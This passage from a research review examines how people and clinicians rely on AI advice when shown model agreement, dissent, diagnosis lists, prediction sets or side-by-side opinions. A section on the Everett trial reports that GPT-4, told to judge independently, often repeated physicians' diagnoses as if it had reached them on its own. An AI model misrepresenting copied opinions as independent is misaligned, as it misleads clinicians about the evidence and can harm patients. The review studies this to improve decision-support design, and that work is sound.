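| Majority right, unanimous: switched to it | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Majority right, split two to one: switched to it | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Majority wrong, unanimous: kept correct answer | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Majority wrong, split two to one: kept correct answer | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Unanimous panels made people much more likely than split panels did to accept good advice, but also to give up a correct answer for bad advice. All the differences between the two kinds of panel are statistically significant.

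Participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong in either situation. On reoffending, they switched to a unanimous panel's answer 54% of the time when it was right and 58% of the time when it was wrong. On dating, the figures were 59% and 68%. They also became more confident after seeing a unanimous panel and less confident after seeing a split one.

Following a unanimous panel can still be sensible if unanimous panels are right more often than split ones. Tsuchiya and Baba report that the unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants, and that participants' accuracy on the reoffending and dating tasks rose after they saw them. A person who followed unanimous panels more readily than split ones was using real information, even though doing so led her to abandon some correct answers.

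The income task is less reassuring. When participants disagreed with a unanimous panel of three, they switched to its answer 84% of the time, but their accuracy on those cases did not improve. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that participants' accuracy was already high. If so, many of the unanimous cases were easy, and the participant and all the trees already agreed on them. When they disagreed, the panel may have been right no more often than the participant. A panel's accuracy across all unanimous cases can therefore overstate how much people should trust it when they disagree with it.

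The comparison also does not prove that seeing agreement caused every change from a right answer to a wrong one. Tsuchiya and Baba assigned the size of the panel at random, but the trees' predictions determined which cases were unanimous. A profile that three trees all got wrong is probably misleading to people too, so a participant who first got it right may have been less sure of her answer to begin with.

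### One dissenter, or two

Asch's finding about allies suggests that one dissenting model might make it easier to resist a wrong majority. The results with five advisors only partly support this.

| Five advisors | All five agree | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: switched to a correct majority | 99% | 80% | 31% |
| Income: kept a correct answer | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| Reoffending: switched to a correct majority | 68% | 35% | 22% |
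| Reoffending: kept a correct answer | 58% | 50% | 84% |
| Dating: switched to a correct majority | 63% | 43% | 24% |
| Dating: kept a correct answer | 44% | 62% | 67% |

A single dissenter made people follow the majority less often on reoffending and dating, but the drop on income was not significant. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that even one dissenter can relieve the pressure to conform.

There is little evidence that a single dissenter improved anyone's judgement. It did not significantly increase the share of their own correct answers that people kept in any task. In the reoffending task, it seems to have done harm, because people rejected more correct advice without keeping more of their own correct answers. When they had first disagreed with the majority, their final answers were right in 67% of cases with a unanimous panel and 37% with one dissenter. Advice from a panel split four to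 one still raised overall accuracy in all three tasks.

People also seem to react to a dissenter more strongly than the vote margin justifies. If the models are equally accurate and their errors are independent, only the margin matters, so a four-to-one vote is as strong evidence as a three-to-none vote. Yet participants with five advisors switched to a four-to-one majority less often (in 74%, 38% and 42% of disagreements on the three tasks) than those with three advisors switched to a unanimous panel (84%, 56% and 63%). The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people and the trees learned from the same data.

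When five advisors split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and participants became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, which they think explains why five advisors helped less than three. Some hesitation was reasonable because a majority of one vote is weak evidence. A display with many models will produce more such splits, leaving the user with more to read and weaker evidence for a decision.

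Participants in the study also reported little pressure from the AI. Their average ratings of how pushy it seemed and how much pressure they felt from it were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and did not rise significantly with the number of advisors. The remaining 88 participants saw three advisors with human faces, names and a conversational tone. If people conformed mainly to avoid an awkward disagreement, these advisors should have swayed them more, but neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly.

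Individuals differed, however. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", while another "felt I had to go along". People may also be reluctant to admit to feeling pressure from software. On balance, most participants seem to have taken agreement as evidence, so it is important to know how they respond when agreement provides no evidence.

### When agreement carries no information

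Mishra and colleagues designed an experiment in which agreement was unrelated to accuracy. They asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, whether the asking price in an advertisement was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers.

A language model judged each advertisement from its photographs, from its specifications (such as mileage and age) and from both together. The judgement from both was the AI's advice. Participants were randomly assigned to see only this advice or to see the model's photo and specification judgements as well, and half of each group also saw written explanations. Each participant judged 16 advertisements. The model's photo and specification judgements agreed for eight and conflicted for the other eight, but Mishra and colleagues selected the advertisements so that the advice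 was right 75% of the time in both sets.

Participants gave only one answer, with the advice already in front of them, so the differences between groups matter more than the percentages themselves.

| | Readings hidden | Readings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Readings agree: accepted correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Readings agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Readings conflict: accepted correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
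| Readings conflict: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the readings agree made people accept the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, while seeing them conflict had almost no effect. Before collecting the data, Mishra and colleagues had predicted that the extra readings would instead help most when they conflicted, by prompting people to look again.

Accuracy still rose by 3.8 percentage points when people saw that the readings agreed. In 100 such advertisements, they would accept about seven more pieces of correct advice and about three more pieces of wrong advice. This net gain depended on the AI being right so often. At the same acceptance rates, showing agreement would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. Across all the advertisements, showing the readings raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

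Written explanations had a similar effect, raising acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% without helping people reject wrong advice. Even the group that saw both the readings and the explanations was right only 66.9% of the time, below the 75% it would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

The participants' trust in agreement was understandable, since agreement does go with accuracy in many real systems. It didn't in this study, but nobody told them so, and nothing on the screen gave them reason to question the assumption. They also never learned which of their answers were right, so they couldn't have found out. Both readings came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice.

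Each half of the experiment's set contained only eight advertisements on which the AI was wrong, so the figures for rejecting wrong advice depend on a small number of cars. Mishra and colleagues didn't record whether people looked at the separate readings, so participants who were shown a conflict may have ignored it or never noticed it.

### How the two experiments fit together

Each experiment covers a weakness in the other. Tsuchiya and Baba used several separate models, as a hospital might, but their unanimous cases differed from their split cases in other ways besides agreement. Mishra and colleagues used only one model, but for the same advertisements, they showed the agreement to some people and hid it from others. People accepted more wrong advice when they could see the agreement, so differences between the cases can't be the whole explanation.

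The car experiment also gives a rough idea of how much the cases matter. When the readings were visible, people rejected wrong advice 21.7 points less often if the readings agreed than if they conflicted. When the readings were hidden, the gap was still 8.7 points, so the advertisements probably caused about 40% of the original gap. The cases may also explain part of the difference in the panels, where people kept correct answers 33 to 39 points less often against a unanimous majority than against a split one. Seeing agreement probably caused a good part of that difference, but not all of it.

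Both results differ from those of Lu and colleagues' experiments on second opinions, in which a disagreeing second opinion lowered reliance on the AI and an agreeing one did not raise it. The number of verdicts on each side may explain part of the difference. When an AI and a second person disagreed about a film review, there was one verdict on each side. In the car experiment, the AI's overall advice had to match one of the two conflicting readings, so the advice always had two verdicts for it and one against.

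The panel data fit this explanation. On the income task, participants switched to the AI's answer in 54% of disagreements with a single advisor, 84% with a unanimous panel of three and 44% with a panel split two to one. The figures were 33%, 56% and 28% for reoffending, and 43%, 63% and 35% for dating. Compared with a single advisor, a unanimous panel thus raised reliance by 20 to 30 percentage points, while a split panel lowered it by only 5 to 10. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't test these differences, and the single advisor's figures combine easy and hard cases.

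Mishra and colleagues offer two other explanations for why the conflict had no effect. The display didn't explain what a conflict meant. The photo readings also tended to indicate that the price was reasonable, so people may not have been surprised when the specifications indicated otherwise.

In all three experiments, people changed how much they relied on the AI without becoming clearly better at spotting its errors. Designers therefore can't assume that showing agreement and disagreement will help people judge a case, even if both are informative.

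### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The proposal to keep the panel small has the best support, because Tsuchiya and Baba assigned panel size at random. Three advisors were better than one on two of three tasks, and five brought no clear further benefit. The right number could be different for a clinician with a difficult patient.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate readings only when they conflict, so that people never see the agreement that persuades them. They haven't tested this. In their experiment it would have lowered accuracy, because the AI was right more often than the participants and seeing agreement made them follow it more. It would have been worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice were more than about twice as harmful as rejecting correct advice, as it might be in some medical decisions. Users would also soon learn that when no separate readings appear,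 the readings agree. Clinicians may similarly have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that a disease was absent.

Another untested suggestion is to tell users what a conflict means for reliability. The display might show that the system has been right in 90% of past cases where its readings agreed and in 65% where they conflicted. A hospital could work out such figures only from its own cases with known diagnoses, and they would be useful only if the two percentages differed. In the car experiment, the honest message would have been that conflicts were unrelated to reliability. The closest test with doctors is the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians reasoned better when they saw accuracy ratings and a traffic light next to a language model's recommendations, but they were not told what a disagreement meant.

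Explaining the conflict might also help. In the car experiment, each explanation supported one reading, and none covered why the photographs and the specifications conflicted. However, Mishra and colleagues cite work by Reingold and colleagues, who found that adding each model's reasons to a simple notice of disagreement could increase over-reliance.

The idea behind MEDLEY, preserving dissent, has been partly tested. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend highlighting minority views, but they only observed what happened when a model dissented by chance. They didn't show a dissent to some people and hide it from others on the same case, so their results can't establish that showing it is better than leaving it out.

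Researchers have tested appointed dissenters more directly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate to groups of people making risk predictions. The model could improve the groups' decisions under the right conditions. In *Beyond Recommender*, by contrast, an AI in this role reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. A devil's advocate objects whether the majority is right or wrong, so its objection is evidence of a mistake only if its arguments are better when the majority is wrong. A model that reaches a different answer without being told to disagree may have detected something the others missed.

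Lee and Lee propose showing whether the agents share tools, memory or sources, and slowing users down when agreement forms quickly, but they haven't tested either measure. Labels about shared sources may not work, because in a 2019 study by Yousif and colleagues, cited by Mishra and colleagues, people counted sources that depended on one another as separate confirmation even though they had been told to give weight only to independent ones. If clinicians do the same, a note that two readings come from one model won't be enough, and the display should present them as one opinion from the start.

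## What happens when clinicians see several possibilities or a comparison of opinions?

A doctor who has examined a patient may handle several outputs better than lay people did with film reviews and car prices. A trial could test this by showing some clinicians one model's answer and others the answers of several models to the same cases, but searches of arXiv and PubMed turn up no such trial. Most researchers have instead compared people working with and without AI, as in 67 of the 88 studies of diagnosis that Strong and colleagues reviewed. That comparison can help a hospital decide whether to buy a tool, but not how many answers it should show.

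*First, do NOHARM* (2025) comes fairly close to testing how clinicians respond to several model outputs. Its 101 physicians each worked through six cases, two with ordinary internet resources, two with a single assistant based on GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. Physicians could consult several models in the last condition, but those who did so chose to, and they may have differed from the others. Bokov and colleagues had AI models play a team of specialists and rated the team's reports, but did not study how the reports affected clinicians.

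Researchers have shown clinicians several possibilities from one system and, in one trial, a comparison of the clinician's opinion with the AI's. These tests show whether doctors can use alternatives, but they reveal less about a panel of models because all the suggestions come from the same system.

### Probabilities for several diagnoses

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of showing a neural network's output to people diagnosing skin lesions. The first gave a probability for each of several diagnoses. The second reduced these to a single malignancy score, much as commercial tools already did. The third showed similar images from a collection.

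Clinicians with good AI support were more accurate than clinicians or the AI alone, and the least experienced gained the most. The probabilities worked better than the similar images when people used mobile devices, probably because they take less work to use. A doctor who sees "melanoma 55%, harmless mole 40%" knows at once which two conditions to tell apart, without having to compare a page of similar lesions herself.

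But probabilities also make the AI's top-ranked answer easy to see, and some of the benefit may have come from doctors adopting that answer. Tschandl and colleagues found that faulty AI misled clinicians at every skill level, including experts.

A newer study has the same ambiguity. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with and without a model's probabilities for seven diagnoses. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with the model, and the least skilled clinicians gained the most. The model alone scored 81%, so clinicians could have done just as well by always choosing its most probable diagnosis. No group saw only the top diagnosis, so we can't tell whether the other six probabilities helped.

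### Lists of possible diagnoses

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested lists of possible diagnoses from AMIE, a Google language model adapted for diagnosis. Twenty internal medicine doctors worked on 302 difficult published cases, two to each case. Both doctors first listed up to ten diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using internet search and other references. The other could use these too, but could also question AMIE, and usually started by asking for its ten most likely diagnoses.

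| | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list | Right diagnosis in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors unaided | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

Doctors with AMIE listed the right diagnosis about seven percentage points more often than doctors with search, but ranked it first less than one point more often. AMIE seems to have helped them think of the right disease more than it helped them recognise it as the most likely one. Longer lists may also explain part of the advantage, since the typical doctor named eight diagnoses with AMIE and seven with search.

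On the other hand, the table probably understates AMIE's effect. After using it, doctors added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. After using search, they added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. These counts imply that the doctors given AMIE started about five percentage points behind the others and that their lists improved by about 21 points, compared with 8 for search. Doctors dropped about as many right diagnoses after searching the internet as after consulting AMIE, which is reassuring because it suggests that some people drop a right answer whenever they reconsider it.

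AMIE alone still did better than the doctors who used it, so they must have left out some correct diagnoses it could have given them. In interviews, McDuff and colleagues found that doctors tended to stick to their first list. Several doctors also noticed that their follow-up questions could steer AMIE towards conclusions the evidence didn't support.

Every doctor in the AMIE group could ask for a list, so the experiment can't show whether ten diagnoses are better than one. Spitzer and colleagues compared a list with a single answer, and neither clearly helped their radiologists. A list may help a generalist facing a rare disease more than a radiologist who already knows the possible diagnoses.

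### When the right diagnosis is missing from the list

AMIE's own list left out the right diagnosis in 41% of cases. Two earlier experiments tested the effect of such omissions by deliberately using incomplete lists.

In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) asked 22 physicians at a Japanese hospital to read 16 case histories that software had collected from real patients. Half of the physicians also saw the software's ten most likely diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that the list included the right diagnosis in eight and omitted it in the other eight. Physicians had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses.

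In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues had 90 medical students in Berlin diagnose six simulated patients with breathlessness. Some students had an alphabetical checklist of 17 possible causes, which included the correct one for half of the patients. They knew that the correct cause might be missing. No AI was involved, so neither a ranking nor a reputation for accuracy could sway them.

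| | Correct without a list | Correct with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, right diagnosis on the AI's list | 72.7% | 84.1% |
| Physicians, right diagnosis missing | 38.6% | 30.7% |
| Students, right diagnosis on the checklist | 49% | 75% |
| Students, right diagnosis missing | 49% | 43% |

Only the students' gain was statistically significant. The losses of eight and six points could be due to chance, and the students' loss shrank to three points after adjustment for case difficulty. But both studies were small, so a real loss of several points is still possible. Among the physicians, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, with 57.4% correct with the lists and 56.3% without.

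The students' confidence is more worrying. It rose equally, by about ten points on a scale from 10 to 100, whether or not the checklist included the right diagnosis. Perhaps going through 17 possibilities feels thorough even when the right one is missing.

The checklist also didn't lead students to gather more information. They ordered about 23 of the 30 available tests, compared with 24 in the group without a checklist, although they spent about a minute longer on each patient. This counts only mildly against the idea that seeing alternatives sends people back to the evidence, because students who already order four-fifths of the tests have little reason to order more. Telling students to write down every diagnosis they considered raised accuracy from 49% to 53%, a difference that could be chance. The checklist therefore seems to have worked by supplying the right answer.

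A list can also supply wrong answers. In Harada and colleagues' study, in 15% of the cases that physicians diagnosed with the AI's list, every diagnosis they wrote down was a wrong one from the list. The rate was 25% for interns and 9% for fully trained doctors. Some of them would surely have had the same wrong ideas unaided. But physicians without lists were right only about half as often on the cases the software had missed as on the others, so the cases where doctors most need their own ideas also tend to be the ones they find hardest.

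### Sets with a guaranteed coverage rate

*Conformal prediction* produces a list of diagnoses, called a prediction set, whose length can vary by case. Unlike a fixed list of ten, it can be shorter for a simple fracture than for a puzzling fever. The method includes enough diagnoses for the sets to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows. For each patient, it looks up the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. It then finds the tenth lowest of these 99 probabilities, say 15%. For every new patient, the display shows each diagnosis that the model considers at least 15% likely. If the model gives heart failure 50%, pneumonia 30%, a clot in the lung 16% and asthma 4%, the doctor sees the first three. If it gives heart failure 92%, she sees only heart failure.

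The method works because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the hospital added her to the 99, she would have a 10 in 100 chance of landing among the lowest ten, and only then would the right diagnosis miss the cut-off. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model produces longer lists. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that requiring more certainty also lengthens the list, because the method raises the chance of including the right diagnosis by offering more options.

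The guarantee holds on average across patients, not for each one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also describes this limit. For example, the sets could include the right diagnosis for 94% of patients with common diseases but only 54% of those with rare ones. If a tenth of the patients have rare diseases, the overall rate is still 90%. The guarantee also no longer holds when the patients differ from those used to set the threshold, as they would if the hospital took its threshold from another hospital.

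Varying the length seems to help people. In three experiments on non-medical tasks, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that people were more accurate with variable-length sets than with fixed-length ones, though not always faster. It remains unclear how variable-length sets compare with other ways of showing uncertainty, such as a single answer with a probability.

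Medical researchers have so far learned more about prediction sets than about how doctors might use them. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets for images of cervical cells with several experts' labels for each image. The sets reliably included the true class but often included unlikely ones too. Doctors may soon stop reading the sets if they have to dismiss an implausible class in every one.

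*Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* applies the method to lung cancer, where the model predicts whether a patient will respond to treatment. If the set contains both outcomes, the measurements are not enough to tell whether the patient will respond. The right reaction is to watch the patient more closely or do further tests rather than change the treatment. This interpretation is sensible, but doctors may not reach it without guidance. Clinicians seem to have misread the withheld predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, and they might just as easily treat a diagnosis outside a 90% set as ruled out, even though the set omits the correct diagnosis for one patient in ten.

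### Labelled X-rays beside the verdict

Doctors can also compare the patient's image with past cases. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians an AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray together with four other X-rays on which doctors had confirmed that diagnosis. This was meant to let physicians check the AI's diagnosis by looking for the same features in their own patient's X-ray.

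Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three under each of four conditions: no AI, the AI's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with an optional heatmap, and the diagnosis with the four examples. The researchers picked images so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them.

| Physicians' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
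| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four labelled X-rays | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues report that the examples produced the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but that figure covers only the X-rays the AI got right. Calculated from the table, accuracy across all the X-rays was about 55% with the examples and 52% with the diagnosis alone. A physician who accepted every AI diagnosis would have scored 67%. The advantage of the examples is also small compared with the margin of error, which is about 12 points either way for each figure in the "AI right" column.

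The examples were meant to help physicians check the AI, but they didn't help them catch its mistakes. This may be because they illustrated only the diagnosis the AI had chosen. If the AI mistakes fluid around the lung for a tumour, four X-rays of tumours show the physician what a tumour looks like, but not what fluid looks like. Examples of the second most likely diagnosis would let her compare the two. The images the AI got wrong were also hard ones, which physicians without AI diagnosed correctly only 24% of the time, and it is difficult to correct the AI on an image you can't diagnose yourself.

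### A trial that set two opinions side by side

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing AI as an advisor. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working through a case with a physician, but no extra training. The physician and the AI each assessed the case. The system then listed the candidate diagnoses in a table, showing who had proposed each one, where the two agreed and disagreed, and the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss any of it with the AI.

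Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers randomly assigned 27 to see the AI's opinion first and 43 to answer first with help from ordinary references. The second group then pasted their answers and the case into the system, read its output, and kept or revised their answers. Physicians gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from marked it on a 19-point scale.

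| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both gains over ordinary resources were statistically significant. But the 75% is the average for the answers that the 43 physicians gave before they consulted the AI, not the result of a separate control group. Their later rise to 82% therefore includes any gain they would have made from a second look at the case. The 85% avoids this problem because it comes from different physicians, though there were only 27 of them.

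For the AI alone, the paper's results section reports an average of 87%, but its abstract reports 90%. The abstract apparently rounds the median of 89.5% mentioned in the discussion and lists it alongside the physicians' averages. The figure comparable to those averages is 87%. It comes from only 30 AI answers, and neither group of physicians differed from it by more than chance could explain. On this evidence, physicians improved with the AI's help but did not outperform it.

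Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the collaborative design. An earlier trial with the same cases and scoring had found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4, even though the model alone had scored about as well. This suggests that the design helped, but the trials differed in other ways. In the earlier trial, 32% of the physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, and each session of the later trial opened with a live demonstration. The later trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the design from the effects of these differences.

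There is also little sign that the table of agreements and disagreements raised the scores. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first could choose whether to look at the table, and they did at least as well as those who received it automatically. In 10% of the second-opinion cases, the system failed to produce the table. The AI's five diagnoses and seven suggested next steps may have produced most of the improvement, as the lists did for doctors using AMIE.

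### Who should give an opinion first?

Overall scores were three points higher when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points. The advantage was larger, at 8.9 points, and statistically significant for the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. The confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 16 points, so the true benefit could be small.

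A physician who reads the AI's opinion before forming her own may find it more persuasive because she has no answer to defend. This helps when the AI scores 87%, but with a less accurate AI, it would lead physicians to adopt more mistakes. The result is therefore a poor basis for a general rule about whether the physician or the AI should give an opinion first.

Another advantage of having the physician go first is that it leaves a record of what the AI changed. Among the 146 second-opinion cases, the score for actionable decisions rose in 52 after the physician consulted the AI, and perfect scores increased from 61 to 88. The score fell in 12 cases (8%), in 11 of them by one point out of four.

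That is more than four improvements for every decline, but point counts are a poor measure of harm. A lost point might mean a physician swapped one reasonable test for a slightly less useful one, or that she dropped an urgent one. A decline also doesn't prove that the AI gave bad advice, since doctors who used internet search in the AMIE study dropped some correct diagnoses too. Everett and colleagues sensibly call for studies that measure how often such declines happen and how badly they could hurt patients.

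### Dialogue and confidence

Many of the physicians did not collaborate with the AI in the sense of discussing the case with it. In the second-opinion group, 14 of 43 entered only the case and their answers and wrote nothing more, but all 14 still changed something in their answers. In the first-opinion group, 3 of 27 wrote nothing further. Some of the messages in the second-opinion group were pleasantries, such as "Thanks for your help!"

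Silence isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a doctor who recognises that a good suggestion fits the patient has no need to discuss it. But the silent physicians used the system much as they would have used a well-written reference book.

At least 95% of each group agreed that working with the AI was a valuable collaborative experience, and 96% or more said that seeing its recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. But the scores for actionable decisions rose in only 36% of second-opinion cases. Confidence seems to have grown more widely than accuracy, although the survey asked about confidence only once, at the end, so the answers can't be matched to individual cases. The students with an incomplete checklist showed the same pattern.

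In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) offer a reason chat produces so little discussion. They watched 12 clinicians use AI on complex written cases. In open conversation, the clinicians mostly looked things up, scanned the reply for one detail that confirmed what they thought, and moved on. They compared and criticised the AI's reasoning more when it was shown in a visual layout, and engaged more deeply when the AI took the role of a specialist who needed a formal note about the patient.

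The same clinicians disliked probabilities and interfaces with nested layers. This is a problem for displays that list a probability for each diagnosis, and for MEDLEY's plan to show the alternatives only after a click. The study was small and did not measure accuracy, so we can use it to suggest designs but not to rank them.

### When the AI repeats the doctor's diagnoses

When the physician went first, the AI received her answers together with the case and was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed that the AI's analysis often didn't seem independent, so Everett and colleagues checked afterwards. They took 29 sets of physicians' initial answers to two of the six cases and counted how often the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained everything the physician had proposed. For comparison, they used 29 analyses of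 the same cases from the other group, in which the AI had not received a physician's answers.

| | AI had received the physician's answers | AI had not |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the physician's diagnoses on the AI's list | 48% | 3% |
| All of the physician's next steps on the AI's list | 52% | 24% |

The sample is small and the analysis was unplanned, but 48% and 3% correspond to about 14 cases and one case, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The AI's output apparently repeated the physician's ideas as if the AI had generated them independently.

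To see how much this weakens the AI's agreement as evidence, suppose a doctor has a 75% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 1. An independent AI would agree with her 80% of the time when she is right and 10% when she is wrong. By Bayes' rule, its agreement multiplies her odds by eight, to 24 to 1, which is a 96% chance of being right.

Suppose the AI copies her in some cases and works independently in the rest. To raise the overlap from 3% to 48%, it would have to copy her in roughly 46% of cases. It would then agree with her 89% of the time when she is right and 51% of the time when she is wrong, so its agreement would raise the odds that she is right only to about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. Copying would also make the AI worse at its main job of catching her mistakes. It would contradict only 49% of them, compared with 90% for the independent AI.

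When an AI takes a physician's opinion into account, its agreement with the physician isn't a separate piece of evidence, but a table that marks a diagnosis as proposed by "both" presents it as one. The physician's opinion is useful information that a sensible colleague would also consider, and using it may make the AI's answer more accurate.

Clinicians are also likely to trust a model's echo of their own opinion more than they should. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, nurses and other clinicians described trusting a warning system more when it matched their own impression of a patient and less when it didn't. One nurse would have cited a matching warning as evidence that the patient needed treatment. The match could be real evidence with that system, but if a system had read her notes first, its warning would partly repeat her own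 opinion.

An AI that isn't shown the doctor's answer can't copy it, but both can still make the same mistake because some lesions look like something else. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) examined skin images that several neural networks had all misclassified. Dermatologists recognised none of the basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, in these images, but recognised 62.5% of those in a comparison group.

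Software could easily prevent the AI from copying the physician's answers by sending it only the case, storing its analysis, and adding the physician's answers only for the comparison. The trial relied instead on an instruction in the prompt, which the model didn't reliably follow. A few physicians misread the procedure and pasted in only the case, which gave the AI a better chance of forming an independent opinion than the correct procedure did.

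### How would the physicians have handled bad advice?

The trial can't show whether the physicians relied on the AI at the right times. The researchers did not insert errors into its advice, and a physician who copied every answer would have scored about 87%. The physicians' average scores of 82% and 85% could therefore reflect careful judgement, copying most of the advice, or both.

Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would require sorting the disagreements by whether the clinician or the AI was correct. The second-opinion group's answers before and after the AI's advice would make some of this sorting possible, but the published scores combine diagnoses, evidence and next steps into totals. Flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan, and nobody knows whether a table of agreements and disagreements would have made the drop smaller.

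The comparison may be biased, because the AI that wrote one of the two opinions also wrote the critique of both. If it has confidently misdiagnosed a patient whom the physician diagnosed correctly, its critique may well present the correct diagnosis as wrong, in an orderly table that looks impartial. A fair test would plant errors in the AI's opinion, have the same AI write the comparison, and count how many physicians kept their own correct diagnosis. Another group could see a critique from a different model, which might be less likely to support the mistake.
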